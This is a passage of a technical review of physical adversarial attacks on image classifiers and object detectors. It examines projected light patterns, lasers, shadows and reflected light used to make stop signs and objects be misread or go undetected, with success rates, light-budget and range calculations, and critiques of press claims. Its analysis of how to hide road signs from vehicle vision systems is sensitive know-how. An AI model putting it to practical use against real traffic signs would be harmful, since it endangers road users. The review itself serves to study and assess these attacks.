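At 120 lux, the search found patterns that almost eliminated the stop-sign probability in simulation. At 600 lux, the value for GTSRB-CNN was 9.12, or about 0.46 per picture. This figure includes the two penalties, but most of it is probably the remaining stop-sign probability. The attacker can therefore tell, before projecting a pattern, that it is likely to fail. As with OPAD, a poor result does not prove that no better pattern exists.

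### Several classifiers and cameras

SPAA makes a separate pattern for each classifier and was designed for a fixed camera. In *CAPAA*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tried to find one pattern that would fool several classifiers and still work after the camera moved. Their method adds the losses for three classifiers, so each step takes all three into account.

The program also multiplies the gradient by a map of the areas that most affect each classifier's answer, which concentrates the pattern on the object. Changes to the background are less useful because they may leave the picture or disappear behind the object when the camera moves.

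Li and colleagues tested ten objects, including a teddy bear and a slow cooker but no traffic signs. They photographed each one from the original position, from four other angles up to 30 degrees away, and with two other zoom settings. CAPAA caused a wrong answer in 82.0% of cases, compared with 64.7% for SPAA, even though SPAA could use a separate pattern for each classifier. Targeted attacks succeeded much less often.

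The higher success rate came from attacking the classifiers together, not from the map of important areas. A version of CAPAA without the map also reached 82.0%, while a version that used the map but attacked each classifier separately reached only 61.8%. The map made the pattern less visible, reducing the average colour difference from 4.66 to 3.83 at the strongest setting.

CAPAA's advantage over SPAA also shrank on classifiers that the search had not used. On four such networks, CAPAA succeeded in 29% to 58% of cases, only two to four percentage points more than SPAA. This matters because attacks on commercial cars have to rely on this kind of transfer.

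CAPAA still computes its pattern from one camera position. In *VIPA*, Han, Deng and Huang (2026) averaged over positions, as in EOT. They photographed each scene from 18 viewpoints and built a three-dimensional model to predict how a projection would look from each one. The search then averaged the loss over all 18 views and three classifiers.

They photographed the projected patterns on five indoor scenes from 20 new viewpoints. Each figure below is the success rate averaged over these scenes and the three classifiers.

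| Method | Any wrong label | Chosen wrong label |
|---|---|---|
| SPAA | 58.3% | 7.2% |
| CAPAA | 56.9% | 18.8% |
| VIPA | 74.9% | 32.0% |

CAPAA did slightly worse than SPAA at causing any wrong label, so its large lead in its own test did not carry over to these scenes, viewpoints and classifiers. VIPA's lead is consistent with a separate test on three other scenes, in which searching with nine views instead of one raised the success rate for causing any wrong label from 50.7% to 79.3%. The average colour difference also rose slightly, from 1.45 to 1.56, consistent with Athalye and colleagues' finding that covering more views requires larger changes.

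Even with 18 views, VIPA failed to produce the chosen label about two times out of three. The paper lists camera positions for only one scene, and all of them were less than a metre from the object. VIPA also needs about 45 minutes to an hour of computing for each new scene. It handles changes in viewpoint better than CAPAA, but it has not been tested on road signs or at driving distances.

### Learning on the real object

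PAPLA, the system Biton, Shams and colleagues (2025) present in *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World*, works without a projector-camera model. It projects a patch onto an object, photographs it, updates the patch with an existing digital attack, and repeats. Because it projects and photographs every patch it tries, it automatically accounts for the paint, the ambient light, the camera and the limits of the projector.

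Biton and colleagues attacked six ceramic cups that differed only in colour, using the same detector and lighting. The detector's confidence fell by 100% on the white, light grey and yellow cups, 78% on green, 46% on orange and 45% on blue. These figures average only three runs per colour, but they agree with the feasibility analysis, since light-coloured surfaces reflect more of the projector's light and allow larger changes.

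Outdoors, the detector YOLOv4 stopped detecting a parked car, as its confidence fell from 0.95 to 0. Its confidence for a stop sign fell from 0.95 to 0.39, a borderline result because Martinovic and co-authors had counted a sign as detected by the related YOLOv3 at any confidence above 0.4.

When the program learns on the real object, noise in the photographs makes it harder to determine whether a change to the patch has helped. Even in a laboratory with constant lighting and no projection, 78% of pixels differed on average between photographs taken 30 seconds apart. Outdoors, the model's confidence fluctuated from round to round. The object must also stay still, and the attacker must keep a camera pointed at it throughout the search.

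Biton and colleagues compared PAPLA with digitally computed patches printed as stickers. In one indoor test with a small stop sign, YOLOv3's confidence stayed at 1.00 with the sticker and fell to 0 with PAPLA. But PAPLA both learned its patches on the real object and projected them, and they changed the picture about four times as much on average as the stickers did. Biton and colleagues did not test a digitally computed patch shown through the projector, so their results don't show how much of PAPLA's advantage came from learning on the real object and how much from brighter, more visible light.

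## What did the Purdue experiment show on real objects and a real stop sign?

Gnanasambandam, Sherman and Chan tested OPAD on a few household objects and a metal stop sign. They counted successes and failures only for the household objects, so those tests are the best evidence of how often the method works.

### Four household objects

In the main test, Gnanasambandam and colleagues attacked a cardigan, a basketball, a coffee mug and a teddy bear. They used two standard classifiers, VGG-16 and ResNet-50, which sort photographs into the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, a public image collection. The four target labels were poncho, wool, buckler (a small round shield) and whiskey jug. The group used two ways of limiting the size of the change and made one pattern for each combination of object, label, classifier and limit, for a total of 64 attacks.

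An attack succeeded if the classifier gave the camera's picture the target label, which would happen about once in 1,000 attempts by random guessing. 31 attacks (48%) succeeded. The table shows the number of successes out of four, with the average confidence in the target label in brackets.

| Object | Poncho | Wool | Buckler | Whiskey jug | All targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cardigan | 4 (0.85) | 4 (0.74) | 4 (0.48) | 4 (0.65) | 16 of 16 |
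| Basketball | 2 (0.46) | 1 (0.27) | 3 (0.72) | 2 (0.51) | 8 of 16 |
| Mug | 0 (0.10) | 0 (0.14) | 1 (0.18) | 3 (0.34) | 4 of 16 |
| Teddy bear | 0 (0.13) | 3 (0.22) | 0 (0.08) | 0 (0.05) | 3 of 16 |

The classifier made little difference, with 17 successes out of 32 on VGG-16 and 14 on ResNet-50. So did the size limit, with 16 successes at one limit and 15 at the other. The object mattered much more, which Gnanasambandam and colleagues attribute to its surface. They think the cardigan and the ball respond well to projected colours, while the mug and the teddy bear have a small feasible set, so the projector can change their appearance in only a few ways.

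This is plausible for a mug, since glazed surfaces produce glare. It is less convincing for a teddy bear, because the group's analysis lists fabric among the easy materials. The group measured colour mixing matrices for the four objects but did not publish them. Those matrices would have shown whether the bear's surface responds poorly to the projector.

The target label also mattered. Attacks on the ball, mug and bear succeeded most often when the target resembled the object: a round shield for the round ball, a jug for the mug, and wool for the furry bear. Those three pairs had 9 successes in 12 attempts, while the other pairs for these objects had 6 in 36. Picking the pairs after seeing the results exaggerates the contrast, but it suggests that an attack is easier when the object and target are already similar to the classifier. Attacks on the cardigan may have done well partly because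 two of the four targets, poncho and wool, are so close to it.

The paper attributes the failures to the optics rather than the search for a pattern. The group could have tested this by running the same 64 attacks on a computer without the projector's limits. If the model had easily been made to classify the mug as "wool" there, the optics would be the likely cause of the failure. The group did not report such a comparison.

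### A book with fifteen targets

In the second test, Gnanasambandam and colleagues checked whether OPAD needs a separate colour correction for every pixel. They compared its correction with a simpler one from *Adversarial Light Projection Attacks on Face Recognition Systems* (Nguyen, Arora and colleagues, 2020). Nguyen and colleagues had projected colours onto a white background, photographed them, and fitted one rule for converting the desired colours into projector inputs. That rule accounts for the projector and the camera but not for the object's colours.

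The Purdue group tested both colour corrections by attacking a real book, with VGG-16 as the classifier and 15 randomly chosen target labels, including "American alligator", "bobsleigh" and "espresso maker". They replaced the older method's face-matching goal with their own, so the two attacks differed only in the colour correction. OPAD produced the target label 10 times, and the global correction did so 3 times.

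OPAD also succeeded on all three labels for which the global correction worked. The methods therefore gave different results on seven labels, and only OPAD succeeded on those. If the methods were equally good, the chance that all seven would favor the same one would be 1 in 64. This is fairly strong evidence for correcting each pixel separately, although it comes from a single book.

The original face attack still often succeeded in a room with fixed lighting. Nguyen and colleagues had 25 people try to pass as the actor Rowan Atkinson. Two open-source face recognition systems accepted 23 and 21 of them, and a commercial system whose internals the team did not know accepted 15. The team filmed each person for about 30 seconds and counted the attempt as a success if any captured picture matched, which is a more lenient test than a single photograph. A face varies less in colour than many book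 covers, so a single correction may be enough for a face.

### How strong the pattern had to be

Gnanasambandam and colleagues tried to make the classifier label the book as a comic book or a pretzel. They report these outputs at four values of α, the limit on the recorded change.

| Target label | α = 0.1 | α = 0.5 | α = 1.0 | α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comic book | book | packet | comic book | comic book |
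| Pretzel | book | book | packet | pretzel |

In both rows, the classifier switched first to "packet", which was not the target, and then to the target label. An attacker who only wanted a wrong answer could therefore have used a weaker pattern. Neither attack on the book reached its target at α = 0.5, which was the limit in half of the 64 attacks on the household objects. Stronger and more visible patterns would probably have raised the 48% success rate.

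The results may also vary between attempts. The 15 labels in the earlier test included "pretzel". If the published results are in the same order as the group's list of labels, the pretzel attack succeeded in that test but failed in this one at the same strength (α = 1.0). The group did not report repeating any attack, so the size of any such variation is unknown.

### Black-box and untargeted attacks

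The paper's summary says that OPAD works for white-box, black-box, targeted and untargeted attacks, but all the reported attacks are targeted. According to the supplement, the group skipped untargeted attacks because they are much easier.

The group gave two examples of black-box attacks. A pattern computed on VGG-16 made ResNet-50 misclassify a fountain, and one computed on ResNet-50 made VGG-16 misclassify the teddy bear. The group did not report how many other transfers they tried. Both classifiers learned from the same collection of photographs, which makes transfer between them easier than transfer to a carmaker's private model.

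### The stop sign

The stop-sign attacks targeted GTSRB-CNN, the small sign classifier that Eykholt and colleagues trained for their sticker attack. Outdoors, the classifier read the sign correctly under plain grey light but as "speed limit 30" under the computed pattern.

In two further tests, the Purdue group tried to make the network classify a metal stop sign as "speed limit 60". They wanted to know whether a pattern would also work on a nearby camera with a different position or settings. They moved the camera 30 degrees around the sign, then zoomed in and out. The network kept classifying the sign as "speed limit 60" until they zoomed out a long way, when it went back to "stop".

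The researchers do not explain this failure, but loss of detail is the likely cause. For the household objects, they changed all the pixels in each 8-by-8 block in the same way, whereas the stop-sign patterns could differ at every pixel. Fine patterns like these are the first to disappear when the sign is small in the picture.

The other test varied the camera's ISO setting, which controls its sensitivity. The group computed the pattern for ISO 800, but it also worked at 200, 400 and 1600. Lowering the sensitivity darkens the sign and the pattern in proportion, so the contrast between them remains. At ISO 3200, saturation hid much of the pattern, and the network again classified the sign as a stop sign.

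Li and colleagues warn that even small camera movements can greatly weaken a projector attack, which seems to contradict the 30-degree result. The object's shape may explain the difference. On a teddy bear or a slow cooker, part of the pattern can disappear behind the object as the camera moves. A stop sign is flat, so the whole pattern stays in view and only looks narrower. But the Purdue group reported only one such camera movement, so it is unclear at what angle the attack would fail.

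The supplement gives average recorded changes of 2.1 and 3.2 brightness levels out of 255 for two stop-sign patterns, compared with 3.1 to 6.9 for the other objects it lists. These small averages can hide larger changes in parts of the picture. Gnanasambandam and colleagues describe OPAD's changes as "minimally perceptible" in one passage and conclude in another that they cannot be made unnoticeable. *VIPA* includes a table that rates OPAD's stealth as medium, because the patterns have a visible structure, and rates SPAA, CAPAA and VIPA as high. Bingyao Huang is an author of all three.

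### What the stop-sign tests left out

Across the outdoor scene and the two later tests, the paper presents ten photographs of a stop sign under an attack pattern, and the network misread eight of them. These photographs don't establish a success rate, because the group chose them to illustrate particular conditions and did not report how many patterns it tried. The group attacked no other kind of sign, and it did not report the distance to the sign or any measurement of the ambient light.

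Eykholt and colleagues had tested the same network, GTSRB-CNN, more thoroughly with stickers. It correctly classified 99.4% of 181 photographs of clean stop signs. With stickers on the sign, it gave the target label, "speed limit 80", from 12 of 15 camera positions and in 87.5% of the sampled frames from a moving car.

The Purdue paper has fewer pictures of the clean sign for comparison; it includes one at ISO 800, for example, but none at the other four settings. The pattern is still the most likely cause of the misreading, because the network gave the same target label at all four settings where the attack worked. But the experiment did not measure how often an approaching car's camera would capture a misleading picture. Other groups later measured projector attacks from moving cars.

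The group also did not test a detector, so it is unknown whether the projected light would make the sign harder to find. The tests show that one small classifier can misread a real stop sign under projected light, but not that the attack would fool a complete traffic sign recognition system.

### How the press described it

Several accounts went further. In *New advances in adversarial attack using computational optics* (2021), Purdue University asked readers to imagine a hacked stop sign that a car misreads as "Speed limit 60mph", and credited the researchers with making this possible. The experiment involved no car. The unit is also wrong, because GTSRB's signs are German and give limits in kilometres per hour. *GTSRB Visual Key* (Johns, 2025) lists the two labels as "Speed limit (30 km/h)" and "Speed limit (60 km/h)", which are about 19 and 37 miles per hour.

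Purdue University also wrote that the researchers could make an object look like any desired class in a single shot. OPAD needs only one projection per attack, but 33 of the 64 attacks on the household objects failed.

The Next Web's *Researchers fooled AI into ignoring stop signs using a cheap projector* (2021) said the attack could make an AI see, or not see, whatever the attacker wants. It linked the result to "a major flaw" in Tesla's reliance on cameras, but acknowledged further down that the researchers had not tested driverless vehicles and that carmakers might already have a solution. The experiment involved no Tesla software, so it is not evidence of a flaw in Tesla's system.

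Hackread's *‘Optical Adversarial Attack’ uses low-cost projector to trick AI* said that the method can trick self-driving cars and so cause accidents, but did not mention that nobody had tried it on one. The AI Incident Database (2021), a public archive of reports about harm from AI, includes it as report 2482, although the article describes a research demonstration rather than an accident.

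## Does the attack survive daylight, distance and a moving car?

Martinovic and co-authors tested SLAP under measured light, from known distances and from a moving car, which the Purdue group had not done for OPAD. In dim light, their projected patterns hid a stop sign from four models in nearly every frame of video. In a brightly lit room, three of the four models recognised the sign most of the time.

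### Twenty patterns on one sign

SLAP is a hiding attack, which is easier than producing OPAD's chosen wrong labels, so the two sets of success rates are not comparable.

The team placed a real stop sign, 60 cm wide, in a large lecture theatre, with the projector two metres away. They set the ambient light to five levels between 120 and 600 lux, compared with 180 lux under the theatre's normal lighting. At each level they fitted a new colour model and computed a separate pattern for each of two detectors, YOLOv3 and Mask R-CNN, and two sign classifiers, GTSRB-CNN and LISA-CNN. They then filmed the sign with a phone from 1 to 12 metres away, at angles of up to 30 degrees to either side.

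The attack success rate here is the share of video frames in which the model did not recognise the sign. A detector recognised the sign if it drew a box labelled "stop sign" with a confidence above 0.4 for YOLOv3 or 0.6 for Mask R-CNN. A classifier had to give "stop" a confidence of at least 0.5, so a frame could count as a success for the attack even if "stop" was still the most likely label. The team marked the sign by hand in each video and used a tracking program to follow it, so the classifiers did not have to find it.

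Each pattern's test used between 3,438 and 7,862 frames, and the whole experiment used about 105,000. At 30 frames per second, each test is only about 2 to 4.5 minutes of video. Neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so they provide less evidence than the same number of independent images would.

### Success in brighter light

With every colour at full strength, the projector added about 800 lux to the sign. The second column of the table shows this figure divided by the ambient light, and the other columns show the success rates.

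| Ambient light | Projected ÷ ambient | YOLOv3 | Mask R-CNN | GTSRB-CNN | LISA-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 lux | 6.7 | 100.0% | 97.1% | 99.96% | 100.00% |
| 180 lux | 4.4 | 99.9% | 91.0% | 90.53% | 99.95% |
| 300 lux | 2.7 | 96.5% | 14.0% | 56.51% | 99.81% |
| 440 lux | 1.8 | 49.5% | 3.3% | 56.34% | 98.44% |
| 600 lux | 1.3 | 17.8% | 0.4% | 12.79% | 69.05% |

All four models almost always missed the sign at 120 lux. Mask R-CNN detected it again in most frames at 300 lux, while LISA-CNN still missed it in most frames at 600. Martinovic and co-authors noticed that Mask R-CNN sometimes recognised the sign from its octagonal outline alone, which a projector cannot change. It even detected faint reflections of the sign in the windows. However, Mask R-CNN is much slower than YOLOv3, taking about 300 milliseconds per frame compared with 22.

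The simulated scores from the pattern search poorly predicted these differences. At 300 lux, the final scores were similar for YOLOv3 (0.68) and Mask R-CNN (0.86), which suggested that both attacks would work, but on the real sign one succeeded in 96.5% of frames and the other in 14%. At 600 lux, the scores for the two classifiers were almost equally bad, yet LISA-CNN missed the sign about five times as often as GTSRB-CNN.

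In the GTSRB-CNN column, the success rate hardly changed between 300 and 440 lux, even though the ambient light rose by almost half. The computed pattern was probably not the only reason. At 300 lux, GTSRB-CNN missed the sign in only 2.5% of frames with patterns made for YOLOv3 and 0.1% with patterns made for Mask R-CNN. At 440 lux, it missed the sign in 40.3% and 41.1% of frames with patterns made for those same detectors. Something else in the 440-lux videos must have made the sign harder for this network to read, perhaps glare from the floodlight that the team used to brighten the scene. Their indoor results without any projection are for 180 lux only, so this effect can't be subtracted.

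The paper also gives two sets of figures for the classifiers without explaining why they differ. Its comparison across models lists 43.7% for GTSRB-CNN at 440 lux, compared with 56.34% elsewhere, and 57.5% for LISA-CNN at 600 lux, compared with 69.05% elsewhere. Both sets show the same overall decline.

### The light budget

Since a projector can only add light, a point on the sign is darkest under the ambient light alone, A. If the projector can add at most P, the brightest the point can get, relative to the darkest, is:

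contrast = (A + P) / A

The paint's colour cancels out of the contrast if the projected and ambient light have a similar mix of colours. With 800 lux of projected light, the contrast is 7.7 in ambient light of 120 lux and 2.3 at 600 lux. Martinovic and co-authors give 18,000 lux as typical of a sunny day. At that level the contrast is only 1.04, because the projected light is about 4% as bright as the ambient light.

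A contrast of 1.04 means the pattern can change any reading by about 4%. In a camera without a brightness curve, a white letter recorded at 200 out of 255 could rise by about 9 levels, and a dark green area recorded at 15 by less than one. Digital attacks sometimes succeed with changes as small as 9 levels, so this calculation doesn't rule out an attack in sunlight. But at 600 lux the projector could more than double a reading, and the attack still had almost no effect on Mask R-CNN.

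In the dimmest test, the projector's light on the sign was 6.7 times as strong as the ambient light. To match that ratio on a sunny day, the projector would have to put 120,000 lux on the sign, 150 times what it did in the test. Even the weaker ratio from the test at 600 lux of ambient light would take 24,000 lux.

The team suggested that an attacker could work when the ambient light is below 400 lux, on dark overcast days or close to sunrise or sunset. They put a clear sunset at roughly 400 lux and an overcast one at 40. An ordinary cloudy day is much brighter. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports about 7,000 lux in cloudy weather, 18,000 in sun and 80 at night. At 7,000 lux, 800 lux of projected light would be about 11% of the ambient light. The 400 lux limit also looks too high, since Mask R-CNN still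 detected the sign in 86% of frames at 300 lux.

SLAP reports no success rates above 600 lux, so its failure in full daylight is an extrapolation, though a safe one for projectors of this strength. Experiments with other kinds of added light also found that attacks worked less well in bright surroundings. *SwitchPatch* (2025) describes a printed patch whose effect depends on the colour of the light. It worked best in twilight, at around five in the afternoon, and its success rate was close to zero in strong sunlight at two. *The Fluorescent Veil* (2024) presents an attack with fluorescent ink that glows when the attacker triggers it. The attack hid signs more than 80% of the time only below 500 lux, and less than 32% of the time at 3,000 lux.

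Changing the surface of the sign avoids this problem, because sunlight brightens the altered parts along with the rest of the sign. The altered signs in *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* had an overall success rate of 83.3% across sunny, cloudy and night-time tests.

Headlights also add to the ambient light. Martinovic and co-authors found that dipped headlights made a negligible difference. They expected full beams to wash out the pattern but did not test them, reasoning that stop signs are mainly in towns, where drivers keep their headlights dipped. A driver approaching a rural junction at night might well use full beams.

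### How far away the projector can be

The distance from the camera to the sign does not affect the light budget. The projected light and the ambient light both reach the camera from the sign's surface, so their ratio is the same from 5 metres as from 50. Only the size of the sign in the picture changes. The distance from the projector to the sign matters a great deal, however, because the beam widens as it travels. At twice the distance, the same light covers four times the area:

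E(d) = E₁ × (d₁ / d)²

Here E₁ is the light on the sign when the projector is at distance d₁, and E(d) is the light at distance d. A projector that gives 800 lux from 2 metres would give 200 from 4 metres and 32 from 10, unless its lens narrowed the beam.

Martinovic and co-authors calculated that two projectors with more power and narrower beams could put 800 lux on the sign from up to 7.5 metres away for the weaker one and 13 metres for the stronger. They made these calculations for ambient light of 120 lux and tested neither projector.

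The attack's range shrinks as the surroundings get brighter. To keep the same 6.7-to-1 advantage at a clear sunset of 400 lux, the attacker would need 3.3 times as much light on the sign. The formula above implies that the two projectors would have to be within about 4 and 7 metres of the sign. On a sunny day, the stronger one would have to be about a metre away.

Thirteen metres is not a hard limit, because 800 lux is what the team's projector delivered rather than the minimum the attack needs. YOLOv3 still missed the sign in 96.5% of frames when the projected light was only 2.7 times the ambient light, so an attack on that model might work from farther away. A lens with a narrower beam would also extend the range.

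For an attacker, the inconvenience of using a projector or laser may matter more than the exact figure. In *Trapped by Their Own Light*, Tsuruoka, Sato and colleagues (2025) criticise these attacks because they need large equipment and someone within 25 metres of the sign. American design guidelines expect drivers to see a sign from about 100 metres, so the attacker would be in plain view of approaching traffic. Their alternative is a reflective patch that matches the sign by day and shows up in headlights at night. It needs no projector, but the attacker has to attach it to the sign.

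### A drive at dusk

The team also tested SLAP on a private road in Oxford, shortly before sunset in early October. They mounted the stop sign two metres above the ground, with the projector about two metres in front of it, and measured roughly 120 lux on the sign. A car with its headlights on drove towards it at 10 to 15 km/h while a phone inside filmed the approach. The measurements began 18 metres from the sign and ended at about 7 metres, when the sign left the frame.

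LISA-CNN and GTSRB-CNN failed to recognise the sign in every frame, and the two detectors failed in over 77% of frames. For the road test, the team reused the patterns from the lecture theatre at the same light level, which suggests that an attacker could prepare patterns in advance for different times of the evening.

This is good evidence that a projected pattern can keep working as the camera approaches, because the sign grew steadily larger in view, the camera shook with the car, and the lighting was natural. But the conditions were about as favourable as a road can offer, since it was dusk, the projector was very close, and the car was moving at the speed of a bicycle. The car covered the measured 11 metres in 2.6 to 4 seconds, and the paper does not state how many runs it made.

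The phone recorded 240 frames per second, so each exposure lasted at most 4 milliseconds, during which the car moved less than 2 centimetres. In the same dim light, a camera recording 30 frames per second might expose each frame for up to 33 milliseconds. A car at 50 km/h travels 46 centimetres in that time, which would blur the picture more. It is hard to predict whether this would help or hinder the attack, because blur weakens the pattern but also makes an ordinary sign harder to read.

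The short range of distances tested is a more serious problem. A car travelling at 50 km/h and braking gently, at 3 metres per second squared, needs about 32 metres to stop, so it would have to recognise the sign well before the point where this test began. The indoor tests stopped at 12 metres, which leaves SLAP with no results for the distances at which a car at normal speed would need to start braking.

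An earlier version of the paper, by Martinovic and the same co-authors, also includes plots of drives at 190, 280 and 450 lux. The published version omits them, and the text of both versions covers only the drive at 120 lux, so the success rates on the road are for the dimmest of the four conditions.

### Patterns made for another model

To measure transfer, Martinovic and co-authors ran every indoor video through all four models. They also sent some frames to Google's commercial image recognition service, whose internals they did not know. These are the success rates at 120 lux, with one row for each model that the search used.

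| Pattern made for | YOLOv3 | Mask R-CNN | GTSRB-CNN | LISA-CNN | Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 100.0% | 73.4% | 0.0% | 21.5% | 100.0% |
| Mask R-CNN | 98.7% | 97.1% | 0.0% | 15.5% | 100.0% |
| GTSRB-CNN | 40.5% | 37.0% | 99.9% | 51.4% | 72.4% |
| LISA-CNN | 29.4% | 28.1% | 6.8% | 100.0% | 77.1% |

Patterns transferred well between the two detectors, but those made for a detector had no effect on GTSRB-CNN. Patterns from Mask R-CNN worked better on YOLOv3 than the reverse, and the team suggested that complex models make better substitutes for an unknown target. But Mask R-CNN is also harder to fool, which would produce the same difference. Between the two classifiers, which pattern transferred better depended on the light. GTSRB-CNN's pattern worked better on LISA-CNN than the reverse at 120 lux (51.4% against 6.8%), but worse at 180 lux (13.4% against 35.7%).

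Ambient light weakened attacks transferred to another model much more than attacks on a known model. A pattern made for YOLOv3 hid the sign from Mask R-CNN in 73.4% of frames at 120 lux but only 4.0% at 180 lux, the theatre's normal lighting. A pattern made for Mask R-CNN hid the sign from YOLOv3 in 96.3% of frames at 180 lux, 32.0% at 300 lux and 0.1% at 600 lux.

The Google results declined more slowly. YOLOv3's pattern succeeded in 100% of frames at 120 lux, 72.3% at 300 and 23.7% at 600. At 600 lux, all four patterns had similar success rates, between 15.8% and 23.7%.

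These figures probably overstate the effect of the light. The team removed frames from more than 6 metres away because Google's service missed most signs at that distance even without an attack. They did not report how often it missed an unaltered sign in the frames they kept. At 300 lux, the pattern made for Mask R-CNN hid the sign from Mask R-CNN in 14.0% of frames, but from Google's service in 65.9%. The most likely explanation is that the service was already poor at finding stop signs. The samples were also small because the team sent only one frame per second, which gave fewer than 170 frames for each pattern at 120 lux. However, the team made it harder for the attack to succeed by counting the sign as detected whenever Google's confidence was above just 0.01.

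The least encouraging result for an attacker is that the patterns did not transfer at all to a new copy of LISA-CNN. In an experiment reported in the paper's appendix, the team trained this copy from scratch, with the same design and ordinary training, and tested it on the videos of all twenty patterns, including the five that had reliably fooled the original. The new copy missed the sign in 0.0% of frames at every light level. An attacker with access to the new copy might have found other patterns that worked on it.

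This makes the LISA-CNN column in the first table weaker evidence. Its near-perfect success rates describe one set of weights, which the team downloaded from the sticker study by Eykholt and colleagues. Martinovic and co-authors concluded from a separate test that the downloaded classifiers were trained on data with too little variety.

### Later projector tests

YOLOv3 dates from 2018, and no published study appears to have repeated SLAP's measurements on a road sign with a current detector. In the closest later study, *Transient Adversarial 3D Projection Attacks on Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, Zhou, Yan and Liu (2024) used much the same method to hide a car instead of a sign. They tested it on a one-tenth scale model in a lecture room, and extended the method to curved surfaces by modelling how the projected picture bends. The table shows how often each detector missed the car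 from 1.5 metres, averaged over the viewing angles, with and without the projected pattern.

| Ambient light | YOLOv3, attack | YOLOv3, no attack | Mask R-CNN, attack | Mask R-CNN, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 lux | 59% | 0% | 46% | 26% |
| 200 lux | 31% | 0% | 36% | 30% |
| 500 lux | 23% | 0% | 18% | 25% |

The paper's summary reports a success rate of up to 100%, which applies at 100 lux and over a narrow range of distances and angles. The averages are much lower, and they need a baseline because Mask R-CNN often missed the model car even without the pattern. The attack raised the miss rate by only 20 percentage points at 100 lux and 6 at 200. At 500 lux, the detector missed the car less often with the pattern than without it.

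Zhou and colleagues argue that because the car was one-tenth of normal size, their projector distance of 1.5 to 2.5 metres represents 15 to 25 metres on a road. This scaling works for the car's size in the picture but not for the brightness of the projected light. To cover a full-size car from ten times as far away, the same projector would have to spread its light over 100 times the area, so each point would receive one hundredth of the light.

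They also found that the attack works only if the target is still or moving slowly relative to the projector. PAPLA has the same limitation, and in the *VIPA* experiments, even slight accidental movements of the object often forced the team to start again. A road sign is an easier target in this respect because it is flat and fixed to a post, so only the camera moves.

Projected light can also fool newer networks. *VIPA* includes attacks on a vision transformer and on ConvNeXt V2, both newer than any network in SLAP. In its test on three indoor scenes, patterns computed from 18 views caused a wrong label in 90.9% of cases, but the targets were ordinary objects at close range. Biton and colleagues attacked a real stop sign outdoors, with a borderline result, but their detector, YOLOv4, dates from 2020.

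Researchers have tested more recent models on road signs, but with other methods. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* tests six detectors, including YOLOv11, on signs altered without projected light. Kühr and colleagues tested their rotating infrared display on 12 models from up to 20 metres away and also built a visible-light prototype. A display shines directly into the camera, while a projector's light first reflects off the sign. The amount of light reaching the camera therefore differs, so the display results do not show how a projector would perform at that distance.

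## Is a computed pattern needed, or would any light do?

OPAD needs its computed pattern, since neither plain grey light nor an uncorrected digital pattern from the same projector changed the classifier's output. But a laser beam, a shadow or a patch of reflected sunlight can also cause errors, and each can be described with ten numbers or fewer. An attacker can also leave the real sign alone and project a picture of a different sign nearby.

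### A beam, a shadow and a patch of sunlight

In *Adversarial Laser Beam*, Duan, Mao and colleagues (2021) treat a laser beam as a straight coloured line across the camera's picture, described by five numbers: wavelength (which sets the colour), angle, position, width and brightness. In *Shadows can be Dangerous*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2022) use a triangular shadow, described by the coordinates of its three corners. Their program reduces the lightness inside the triangle to 43% and leaves the colour unchanged, which is roughly what they measured in 400 photographs of real shadows.

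The third method uses a mirror to reflect a coloured patch of light onto the object. In *RFLA*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2023) place the corners of the patch on a circle, so that moving them always gives a sensible shape. Eight to ten numbers set the circle's centre and radius, the angles of the corners, the colour and the transparency. Later studies have added other attacks that use simple light, such as the neon attack that *The Outline of Deception* (2025) lists alongside these.

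All three are black-box attacks, so the attacker needs only the classifier's confidences for each picture submitted, not its gradient. Searching for an effective attack this way is practical because there are so few settings to adjust, whereas a projected pattern would require testing thousands of values one by one.

The laser search starts from a random beam and makes a small random change, such as turning it slightly. It keeps the change if the classifier's confidence in the correct label falls, and stops once the classifier gives a different label. If no small change helps, it starts again from another random beam. On 1,000 ImageNet photographs with a simulated beam, one start fooled the classifier ResNet-50 on 72.8% of them. Allowing up to 200 starts raised this to 95.1%, with an average of 834 tries per photograph.

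The other two methods use particle swarm optimisation, which moves a group of candidate solutions around together. In its standard form, each candidate q has a velocity v, and each round updates them as follows:

v ← W v + C₁κ₁(p − q) + C₂κ₂(s − q), then q ← q + v

Here p is the best solution this candidate has found so far, and s is the best found by any candidate. The constants W, C₁ and C₂ weight the terms, and κ₁ and κ₂ are new random numbers between 0 and 1. Each candidate therefore keeps some of its previous direction while moving towards the best solutions. Zhong and colleagues also tried estimating a gradient from the confidences. This worked badly, probably because a pixel is either inside the triangle or outside it, so moving a corner slightly often changes nothing.

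### Results on signs

The table shows how often simulated shadows and reflected light changed the label on photographs of signs. The two teams used different versions of the networks. The shadow tests covered many kinds of sign but excluded the darkest photographs, while the reflected-light tests used 200 photographs of stop signs.

| Simulated attack | LISA-CNN | GTSRB-CNN |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow, triangle | 98.2% | 90.5% |
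| Reflected light, triangle | 68.5% | 100% |
| Reflected light, hexagon | 97.5% | 100% |

The figures for reflected light are probably too high. The simulation replaces up to 70% of a pixel's original colour with a new one, which may be dark, so it can darken a white letter, whereas real reflected light can only brighten it. Wang, Yao and colleagues restricted the colours to ones they had measured for their physical tests, but the success rates from those tests are for printed photographs of ordinary objects. Reflected sunlight changed the label in 39 of 48 photographs, and reflected light from a flashlight changed it in 42 of 48. For a stop sign, they show only a few example photographs.

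The best evidence on real signs comes from shadows. Zhong and colleagues cast a shadow on an American "speed limit 25" sign in daylight and filmed it while moving the camera closer. The network misread the sign in all 220 frames, and in 95.9% of them it read "speed limit 35". They also tested four speed-limit signs in a dark stairwell, using a flashlight in place of the sun. The network misread three of the signs in every frame and the fourth in 95% of frames. However, the team marked the sign by hand in each outdoor frame, so that test did not include a detector. Confusing 25 with 35 is also a smaller error than missing a stop sign.

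Duan and colleagues report that their laser attack had a success rate of 77.43% on a stop sign outdoors, but they do not say how many photographs they took. Their classifier was ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, which has a category for street signs in general but none for stop signs. The test therefore shows that a laser can stop a general photograph classifier from recognising a street sign, but not that it would make a sign classifier read "stop" as something else.

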